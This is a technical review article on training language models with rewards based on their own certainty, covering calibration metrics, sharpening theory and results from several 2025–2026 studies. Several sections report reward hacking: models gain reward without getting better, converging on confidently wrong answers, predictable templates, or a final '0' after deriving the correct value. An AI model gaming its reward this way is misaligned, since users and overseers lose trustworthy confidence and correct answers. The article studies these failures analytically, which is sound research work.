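# Overconfidence and calibration loss from rewarding a language model's own certainty

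## Confidence, calibration and the rewards that pay for certainty

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are one measure of the model's confidence. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence, about seventy of them are right. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train models, with the model's own certainty as the reward and no answer key. This is attractive because correct answers to hard problems are expensive to collect, but a model trained this way may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

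In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on competition mathematics problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a solution was rewarded when its final answer matched the most common answer in the group. During training, the mean reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 steps, nearly every solution ended in the answer 1, whatever the problem, so the model was almost perfectly certain as measured by agreement among its solutions. The correct answer is 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so the remaining accuracy looks like coincidence.

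This is an extreme case, from a baseline run in a paper that proposes a remedy. The same training did far less damage to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, whose accuracy rose from 76.31% to a peak of 79.77% and finished at 75.09%. The amount and kind of harm to expect depend on how one defines and scores confidence.

### Three readings of confidence

Token-level confidence comes from the next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the response gets longer, so researchers often average over its length instead. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several measures in use, including the probability of a single token, the likelihood of the sequence and the likelihood adjusted for length.

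Answer-level confidence measures how confident the model is in its final answer alone. One can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, or sample the model repeatedly and count how often the answer recurs. Counting is coarse with few samples. With eight, agreement can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks for it, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add hedging and refusals to answer as further signals that users interpret. They point out that users normally see only the text and so rely on stated confidence, while token probabilities matter for analysis, training and systems that can access them.

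These readings can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to one problem, six ending in 12 and four in 15. In each solution, the reasoning determines the answer before the model states it, so the answer token gets a probability near 1 all ten times. Agreement across the ten is only 0.6. The average token probability over the full text might be 0.9, since much of a written solution is predictable phrasing, and the model might add "95% sure" at the end. None of these numbers is a mistake, because they measure different things. The answer token's probability is conditional on one line of reasoning, whereas agreement averages over the lines of reasoning the model could have taken.

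*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token-probability confidence and accuracy on the same questions. Mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. Stated confidence remained higher than both in all five models when the request for confidence was worded differently.

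It is less clear why the written number differs so much from the probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two explanations, one that the number is a readout of the same token probabilities that produced the answer, and the other that it reflects a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which works with the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 4B, argues that the readout fails. The entropy of the model's output separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated number does, so the information is present in the model but is lost when the model states its confidence. If that is correct, a reward computed from token probabilities could change those probabilities a great deal while leaving stated confidence roughly the same.

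There is also no settled ranking of the confidence signals. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* describes three earlier comparisons. In one, stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities. In another, token confidence was better on less common questions, and in the third, agreement among samples was better than stated confidence. The paper also shows that the best signal can change with the measurement procedure, even when the answers stay fixed. A claim that a training method "ruins calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

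### Scoring confidence against the truth

Every standard metric takes two inputs per answer: a confidence between 0 and 1, and a judgment of right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. It then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

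where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Here is an invented set of ten answers, six of them right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 too high |
| 0.70 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 too high |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 too low |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) isolates overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. That excludes the last row, so the PCE is 0.16.

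Discrimination is a different property, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. If you draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, the AUROC is the probability that you win, with ties counting as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 0.95 ties with one wrong answer and beats three, for 3.5 points. Each of the two at 0.70 loses to one, ties with two and beats one, for 2 points. The right answer at 0.40 ties with one and loses to the rest, for 0.5 points. The total is 15 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.625, which is slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

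The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the ten answers score 0.259. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one. Some researchers have since built this property into the training reward.

Now keep the ten answers fixed and change only the confidence attached to them.

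| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | PCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above (0.95, 0.70, 0.40) | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.259 | 0.625 |
| Every answer at 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
| Raised in order (0.99, 0.95, 0.90) | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.361 | 0.625 |
| Every answer at 0.99 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.500 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.60, the overall accuracy, produces a perfect ECE but no information about which answers to doubt. *CALIBER* (2026) gives this as the reason ECE can mislead on its own. The Brier score does not fully reveal the problem either. At an accuracy of p, the constant forecast scores p(1 − p), here 0.24, which is better than the original confidences scored, even though they carried some information.

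*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report its confidence while acting in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In the early part of each task, the Brier score improved from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. Always forecasting the success rate there, 0.201, would have scored about 0.161 and so achieved most of that improvement. The paper cautions that its ECE and Brier figures do not establish discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that made confidence nearly constant. A calibration reward lowered ECE by shifting probability among a few frequently used confidence values, but AUROC did not improve.

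The third row of the table shows the opposite case, which matters more for certainty rewards. Confidence has risen everywhere and the ECE has roughly doubled, but the AUROC has not moved because it depends only on order. A researcher using ECE could conclude that training had damaged the model's confidence, while one using AUROC could conclude that it was intact, and both would have read their metric correctly. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples is coarse, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC, which ignores scale. Order may be enough for choosing which answers to send to a human checker, but someone who acts on every answer above 90% confidence needs the confidence values to be accurate.

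ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the groups, a choice that papers rarely justify, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. And it can improve even when the model's confidence does not change. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.98 while training lifts its accuracy from 50% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.48 to 0.38. Ma and colleagues raise this problem and adopt PCE to characterise overconfidence better. PCE stops a change in underconfident groups from masking a rise in overconfidence, but in this example it falls by as much as ECE. A before-and-after comparison therefore still needs to report accuracy and mean confidence.

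### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays 1 for an answer that passes a check against the known solution and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses, scores each with the reward r, and converts the scores into advantages:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

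The update then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in those with a negative advantage. If two responses in a group of seven are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.58 and each wrong one about −0.63. Clipping limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

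*Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the check in the same formula with a certainty reward. In the paper's tests on mathematics, it came close to a correctness reward. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so the absolute level of certainty does not affect the advantages. If all seven responses in a group are hesitant, the update still favours the least hesitant one. When all seven are wrong, a correctness reward scores each of them 0 and produces no advantages. Self-certainty takes continuous values, so one of the wrong responses will nearly always score highest and be reinforced.

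### What the certainty rewards measure

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into those computed from the model's token probabilities along a single response and those computed from agreement across several responses. The table lists the main ones, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j at one position.

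| Reward | Formula | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V·pⱼ), averaged over the response | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, averaged over the response | RENT, EM-RL |
| Sequence log-probability | ln p of each token actually written, averaged over the response | EM-RL |
| Top-two gap | Largest p minus second-largest p, averaged over the answer's tokens | RLSF |
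| Majority agreement | 1 if the final answer is the group's most common one, otherwise 0 | TTRL |

Terms in this literature can be misleading. He et al. call the averaged log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", although it is the log-probability of one sampled text. The label has some basis, because the expected log-probability of a sampled sequence is the negative entropy of the model's distribution over sequences.

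None of the formulas contains the correct answer, but they are not interchangeable, as an example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows. The figures below are illustrative calculations using natural logarithms, not measurements of any model.

| Next-token probabilities | Log-probability of a top token | Negative entropy | Top-two gap | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.36 | −0.94 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
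| 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.36 | −0.70 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| 0.4998, 0.4998, 0.0002, 0.0002 | −0.69 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 3.22 |

The most likely token has the same probability in the first two rows, so the log-probability reward is the same when the model writes that token. The top-two gap is larger in the first row because the second has a strong runner-up. Self-certainty is three times as high in the second row as in the first. It is far higher again in the third row, even though the model is evenly split between two tokens there.

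Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, so it gives the logarithm of every token's probability the same weight, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. A drop in a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0002 therefore counts heavily, even though the model would rarely have written that token. Negative entropy corresponds to the divergence in the other direction. It weights each logarithm by the token's own probability, so unlikely tokens have little effect. Entropy also cannot fall below zero, while self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero. A model trained with Intuitor can therefore raise its reward by ruling out implausible tokens, without choosing between the plausible ones. Whether trained models do this is an empirical question. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty because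 earlier work reported that it is less biased towards long outputs than entropy or perplexity.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a measure of token confidence related to self-certainty. It is the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens, which equals self-certainty plus a constant when k is the size of the whole vocabulary. A small k excludes most of the tail of the distribution.

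Some methods reward the product of the token probabilities without averaging, which favours short responses. A response of 20 tokens at 0.90 each has a product of about 0.12, while one of 100 tokens at 0.95 each has a product of about 0.006. The short response therefore gets the higher reward, although the model was surer of every token in the long one. Averaging the log-probabilities reverses the order, but it also rewards padding, since repeated text is easy to predict. In training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, He and colleagues observed both effects. The product reward made responses shorter, and the two entropy-based rewards made them more repetitive. Self-certainty and majority agreement degraded more slowly.

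A majority-agreement reward depends only on the final answer, not on wording or token probabilities. Some versions use a soft vote. Ye and colleagues, for example, propose rewarding each response with the share of the group that gave the same answer. If eight responses split into groups of five, two and one, the hard vote gives responses in those groups rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the soft vote gives them 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

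Taking more votes helps only when the model already favours the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may by chance miss the answer the model favours, an error that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Or the favoured answer may itself be wrong, in which case a larger sample makes the vote more likely to pick it. For a question with two possible answers, of which the model gives the right one 30% of the time, their bound implies that a vote of 33 samples picks the wrong answer at least 92% of the time. This second error reinforced itself when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the thirty problems of AIME25, a hard American school competition. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start, yet agreement climbed towards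 100%, and accuracy ended at zero. They trained with online Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so this kind of collapse is not limited to GRPO.

### An older idea with one part missing

Rewarding certainty predates language models. He et al. trace it to work on classifiers, in particular entropy minimization (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) and pseudo-labelling (Lee, 2013). Both methods were used for semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. Entropy minimization penalizes uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples. Pseudo-labelling trains the classifier on its own most confident predictions as if they were true. Both methods assume that examples of the same class cluster together, so a good boundary between classes runs through regions with little data. If a classifier is unsure about many examples, its boundary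 probably cuts through a cluster, and training it to be more certain moves the boundary out of that cluster.

Rewarding majority agreement is pseudo-labelling with the majority vote as the label, and entropy rewards are almost the same as entropy minimization in semi-supervised learning. But semi-supervised learning also used some labelled data, which kept the classifier tied to correct answers. A language model trained on certainty alone is constrained only by its starting point and, in some methods, a penalty for moving away from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, accordingly says that entropy minimization is informative only if the starting model already gives useful probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems at hand.

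The second condition is easy to misread. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the entropy-based method RENT, concedes that a model can be confidently wrong and that calibration errors can make the method "fail catastrophically". It also reports that confidence correlated with accuracy in its experiments, and takes this as a sign that the model is "well-calibrated overall". The correlation shows discrimination, which a model can have even when its confidences are all far too high. The third row of the ten-answer comparison is an example, with an AUROC of 0.625 and an ECE of 0.356.

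## The case that rewarding certainty inflates confidence

Suppose a model answers two questions, and on each it gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The likelier answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. A certainty reward doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it is identical for the two questions, and training raises both 0.6s by the same amount. A correctness reward would instead raise the first 0.6 and lower the second.

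Even a model that starts out perfectly calibrated gains reward by becoming overconfident. In a simple case, one can calculate how overconfident it becomes.

### What the reward does to a calibrated model

Training of this kind often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the starting model, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The quantity to maximise is

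J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the second sum is the KL divergence between the two models. Rearranging gives

J = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to 1. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π* itself. This is a standard result, and He and colleagues build their analysis on it.

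Now let the reward be the log-probability of the response under the starting model, r(y) = ln π_ref(y). Then exp(r(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) raised to the power 1/β, and the best model is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

The exponent is always above 1, so likely responses gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. Researchers call this sharpening. A lighter penalty increases the exponent, which makes the sharpening stronger.

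Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 on a set of questions, and each answer is right exactly that often, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. With β = 0.2 the exponent is 6, and since 0.6⁶ is about 11.4 times 0.4⁶, the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. The table gives the outcome for several penalty weights. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

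| Penalty weight β | Exponent | Confidence in the likelier answer | ECE | Accuracy of the likelier answer | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 60% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.9998 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |

Training does not change the accuracy of the likelier answer, because it adds no information about which answers are right. It does raise sampled accuracy, because the model gives its less likely answer less often. A single sample is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 before training and 0.58 at β = 0.2. A researcher who measured only sampled accuracy would correctly report a gain of six points. But sampled accuracy cannot exceed 60%, and by the time it reaches that limit, the model is almost certain of answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

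The calculation assumes that the reward stays fixed at the starting model's probabilities, that the model answers without writing any reasoning, and that training reaches the optimum for every question separately. It also assumes that the starting model is calibrated. If the answers with 0.6 confidence had been right 92% of the time, the same training at β = 0.2 would have reduced the ECE from 0.32 to zero. The formula therefore implies that confidence rises, but whether this opens a gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the starting model's calibration.

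When every question has two possible answers, sharpening keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC does not change. With more answers, the order can change. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to the answers to one question, and on another gives one answer 0.40 and six others 0.10 each. With an exponent of 6, confidence in the leading answer becomes 0.53 on the first question and over 0.99 on the second, because the exponent magnifies the lead over the runner-up. If the original confidences were accurate, the new ones rank the less reliable answer higher.

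Rewarding certainty can also change which answer is most likely when the model writes out its reasoning. The model then assigns probability to whole solutions, and several solutions can lead to the same answer. Suppose three solutions lead to answer A, each with probability 0.2, and one solution leads to answer B with probability 0.4. A is more likely, at 0.6 to 0.4. Raising each solution's probability to the sixth power and renormalizing gives B about 96%. If the model was calibrated before, its most likely answer is now right 40% of the time instead of 60%, and the ECE is about 0.56. A majority-agreement reward does not have this problem, because it adds up all the solutions that end in the same answer.

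Most methods average the log-probability over the length of the response, which weakens the effect on long responses. The exponent becomes 1 + 1/(β × length). At β = 0.2, that is 6 for a one-token answer but only 1.01 for a 500-token solution. In practice, GRPO offsets some of this weakening because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so tiny differences in average log-probability still produce full-sized updates.

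### When the reward moves with the model

The training program recomputes most certainty rewards from the current model, so a response that has just become more likely also gets a higher reward the next time. For the log-probability reward, He and colleagues write the best next model's probability for a response as the starting model's probability multiplied by the current model's probability raised to the power 1/β, leaving out the averaging over response length.

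In the two-answer case, this compounds quickly. If each round reaches its optimum, the exponent on the starting probabilities rises from 1 to 6, then to 1 + 6/0.2 = 31, then to 1 + 31/0.2 = 156. Confidence in the likelier answer rises from 0.60 to 0.92 after one round and to above 0.99999 after two. With a fixed reward, the penalty eventually balances the reward and confidence settles at 0.92. A recomputed reward reaches such a balance only if β is above 1. The exponent then settles at β/(β − 1), which for β = 2 gives a final confidence of 0.69.

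Penalties used in practice are much lighter. He and colleagues train with no penalty by default and test a weight of 0.005. Because GRPO rescales rewards, this number cannot be put directly into the formula, but it is far below the level at which the penalty would stop the process. In their majority-voting runs, the 0.005 weight delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, where a step is one round of sampling and updating. They attribute this to the reward changing with the model, and argue that regularisation designed for fixed rewards cannot steady such a system.

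### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove their main theorem for majority voting. Suppose the model currently reaches the majority answer with total probability p. The reward is 1 for every solution that ends in that answer and 0 for the rest, so the best next model multiplies the probability of every majority solution by exp(1/β) and rescales. The new share of the majority answer is

p* = p · exp(1/β) / [p · exp(1/β) + (1 − p)]

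A real update moves p only part of the way to p*. The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes real progress. Under these assumptions, p converges geometrically to 1. At the ideal rate, the remaining doubt, 1 − p, is multiplied by exp(−1/β) each round, but the proof obtains this rate only if every update reaches its optimum.

In the limit, the model always gives the initial majority answer, and the solutions leading to that answer keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. Answer-level confidence therefore reaches 100%, but the wording of the solutions can stay as varied as before, so token-level confidence may rise much less. A researcher who looked only at token probabilities could miss most of the change.

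According to He et al., sharpening helps when the model's initial confidence aligns with correctness and harms when it doesn't. Training makes the model reliably give its initial majority answer, which raises accuracy if that answer is right and removes any chance of a correct answer if it is wrong. Confidence goes to 1 in either case. If the initial majority answer is right on a share m of the problems, then in the limit accuracy on them is m, confidence is 1, and the ECE is 1 − m. Even a strong starting model with m = 0.9 would end up with an ECE of 0.10, all of it from overconfidence.

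The assumption of a stable majority is safe with many samples but less reliable with few. With the two-answer split of 0.6 to 0.4, eight samples give the weaker answer an outright majority about 17% of the time and tie about 23% of the time, so some updates on such questions favor the weaker answer. He et al. checked the theorem with 1,024 samples per problem, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The most common answer started with a share of between 6.6% and 15.1%. After 50 steps its share was between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the majority answer never changed. These shares directly measure answer-level confidence, which rose from a faint preference to near certainty with no outside information.

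In another check, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems only once, fixed the rewards by a vote among those responses, and made 1,024 updates. Agreement on the training problems reached 100%, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. The setup was deliberately extreme, but the result confirms that optimisation can reach the end point the formula predicts.

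The paper's abstract extends the result to all rewards derived from the model itself, which is more than the paper proves. For the other rewards, the paper sketches a proof that requires a more probable response to always earn a higher reward. The raw probability of a response meets this condition, but the length-averaged log-probability does not always, since a long response can have the higher average and still be far less probable as a whole. He and colleagues treat self-certainty separately because a very likely and a very unlikely response can both have token distributions far from uniform. They still expect it to sharpen the model because it penalises spread-out distributions, but they don't prove this.

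### What happened on individual problems

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects mistakes or only entrenches the model's preferences. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes per problem, with the averaged log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely next token, was right.

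The model became more confident in its greedy answer on all 25 problems. On 22 of them, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong throughout. On the other three, it changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The changes seem to depend on which of the eight sampled responses earned the highest reward. On the two problems where the model's greedy answer went from wrong to right, the most confident sample was usually right, and training moved the model towards its answer. On the problem where the greedy answer went from right to wrong, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it can miss the response with the highest average confidence. This leaves some room for training to change an answer, but three changes in 25 problems suggest not much.

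Sharpening a model on one problem also affects its answers to others. The researchers picked six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong and trained on each alone. In every case, the model went from wrong to right on two unseen problems. These were favourable cases, because the model had also learned to answer both correctly when trained on them directly. The effect on calibration therefore cannot be worked out for each question separately, as the two-answer calculation did. Training on errors also makes the model more confident on other problems, including some where the extra confidence helps.

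### Confidence and accuracy over a full run

On larger training sets, He and colleagues consistently found early gains followed by decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and compared the results with training on the correct answers. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-voting reward kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell.

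Averaged over a group of responses, that reward is the share that give the group's most common answer, so it measures answer-level confidence. He and colleagues also track the accuracy of the sampled responses, which is the average reward they would have earned if graded against the correct answers. They treat a growing difference between confidence and sampled accuracy as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing the task better. This difference is distinct from calibration error, because confidence describes the majority answer while sampled accuracy averages over every response. In the two-answer case before training, for example, confidence is 0.60 and sampled accuracy is 52%, yet the ECE is zero. Once nearly all responses agree, however, sampled accuracy is almost the same as the accuracy of the majority answer, so a large remaining difference means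 that the model is overconfident on the training problems.

Token-level entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, so lower values mean more certainty. It fell faster when rewards were based on majority voting than when they were based on correct answers. Because it fell in both cases, the certainty reward may not be the only cause.

The researchers varied sampling temperature, batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem for five certainty rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. With majority voting, it collapsed within 180 steps when the model gave 32 responses per problem and within 220 when it gave 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More samples reinforce the model's initial preference more reliably. Combining the most stable settings postponed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly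 four passes. For the probability and entropy rewards, sampling at a higher temperature during training delayed collapse and kept certainty more strongly correlated with correctness.

To compare models, the researchers counted the training steps until fewer than 1% of responses received the same reward they would have received if graded against the correct answer. At that level, nearly every response is either part of a wrong majority or a right answer that was outvoted. Once the responses almost all agree, almost no outvoted answers remain, so the model is giving wrong answers with almost total confidence. Under settings chosen to speed up the process, all seven models tested, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, fell below the 1% threshold after 14 to 195 steps. The models that took longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers.

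Small training sets are an exception, at least for accuracy. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. With 32 problems, agreement still climbed towards 100%, but the model stayed closer to its starting point and kept its ability on other problems. He et al. then chose 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them and agreement was still converging towards 100%, yet accuracy on two outside benchmarks had improved, so the run did not count as a collapse by the paper's standards. On its training problems, however, the model was about as badly calibrated as possible. Stable benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is still trustworthy.

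### Conflicting results for self-certainty

Self-certainty, the reward used by Intuitor, is the main point of disagreement. He et al. found it unusually robust. Changing the number of responses per problem or the batch size made little difference, and performance stayed steady but improved little. They also found that a KL penalty does not prevent eventual collapse, with self-certainty the one exception.

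Intuitor failed in two other studies. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen models with it as a baseline for their own method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, average token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats within 60 steps. An entropy of 2.4 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about eleven tokens, and 0.08 to a choice between two tokens where one has a probability above 98%. Responses shrank from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100, with entropy between 0.03 and 0.17. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 22.4% at step 160, against 74.9% for training on correct answers, and eventually reached zero. So for at least 100 steps before accuracy reached zero, the model was nearly certain of every token while still solving some problems.

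Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that held up best under majority voting, still collapsed after about 200 steps with the self-certainty reward.

| | He and colleagues | Joarder and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
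| Models | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B; Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models |
| Training problems | About 17,000, mathematics | MATH training set | 1,024 per model, mathematics or science, none too easy or too hard for it |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty weight | None by default | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Problems and responses per step | 64 × 8 by default | 126 × 7 | 64 × 8 |
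| Length of run | One pass, about 270 steps | 200 to 340 steps | 496 steps |
| Outcome | Stable, little gain | Collapse on Qwen2.5, slower decay on Qwen3 | Collapse |

The KL penalty does not explain the difference, since the study that used no penalty by default had the stable runs and the study with the heaviest penalty had some of the fastest collapses. Run length does not fully explain it either, since He et al. used the same learning rate and batch size as Rahman et al. and trained past the point at which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed.

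The starting model is a more likely explanation. Joarder and colleagues applied the same recipe to four models. All three Qwen2.5 models lost nearly all their mathematical accuracy, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so between steps 80 and 100. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that He and colleagues used, did not collapse. After 200 steps it still had about 81% of its peak accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH-500, although its MATH-500 accuracy was lower than before training. Joarder and colleagues' higher learning rate could explain this decline, which He and colleagues did not see.

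The amount of repetition also differs. Rahman and colleagues used 64 of their 1,024 problems per step, so the model had seen each one about twelve times by step 200, whereas He and colleagues showed each problem once. No experiment isolates this factor, and Joarder and colleagues caution that each of their trajectories comes from a single run. The safest conclusion is that self-certainty can drive some models to near-total token-level certainty within about 60 steps, and that Qwen3-1.7B-Base is less prone to this than the Qwen2.5 models.

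The stable runs do not show that confidence stayed accurate. The model may have earned its reward mainly by ruling out implausible tokens, which would fit a run with little gain and little harm, though this is a guess. The 100-token templates show that the model can also earn the reward by writing text so predictable that one token has most of the probability at nearly every position.

Joarder and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, rewarding each response mainly by the share of the group that agreed with its answer. GSM8K accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 75.0% at step 60, then fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, but this time entropy and response length rose. The model wrote long, uncertain text and then gave the same answer regardless. Agreement among its answers therefore indicated extreme confidence, even though its token-level confidence had fallen.

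Rahman and colleagues give an example of the same split. Late in a majority-voting run on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a mechanics problem, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every response in the group agreed, so the reward was at its maximum. All of the model's answer-level confidence was in a wrong answer, even though it had just written the correct one.

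Combining self-certainty and agreement in one reward makes these failures less likely, because a model that exploits self-certainty with templates does not automatically gain agreement, and one that drifts into long, uncertain text loses self-certainty. In Joarder and colleagues' tests, training with the combined reward stayed stable longer than with either reward alone but still collapsed on Qwen2.5-1.5B between steps 240 and 260. With an extra penalty on the small fraction of tokens that reduce entropy fastest, the model still had 89% of its peak GSM8K accuracy after 340 steps. But neither reward includes a term for correctness, so a wrong answer that the model gives confidently and in every sample still receives the full reward.

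### Where the lost uncertainty was

According to He and colleagues' summary, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early gains to models learning the correct output format, and the later decline to models suppressing transition words at which they are uncertain as their entropy falls. Joarder and colleagues, drawing on the same work, give "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose" as examples. A solution can continue in several ways at such a word, so the next-token distribution is broad, and a reward for certainty penalises that breadth.

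If this account is right, much of the increase in token-level confidence has nothing to do with the answer. A solution without "however" has a higher average token probability than one in which the model stops to reconsider, whether or not the conclusion is correct. Removing these words may also raise answer-level confidence, because solutions in which the model never switches approach are more likely to reach the same answer. That second effect is an inference, and the two kinds of confidence do not have to move together, since agreement became extreme in the cluster-voting run while entropy rose.

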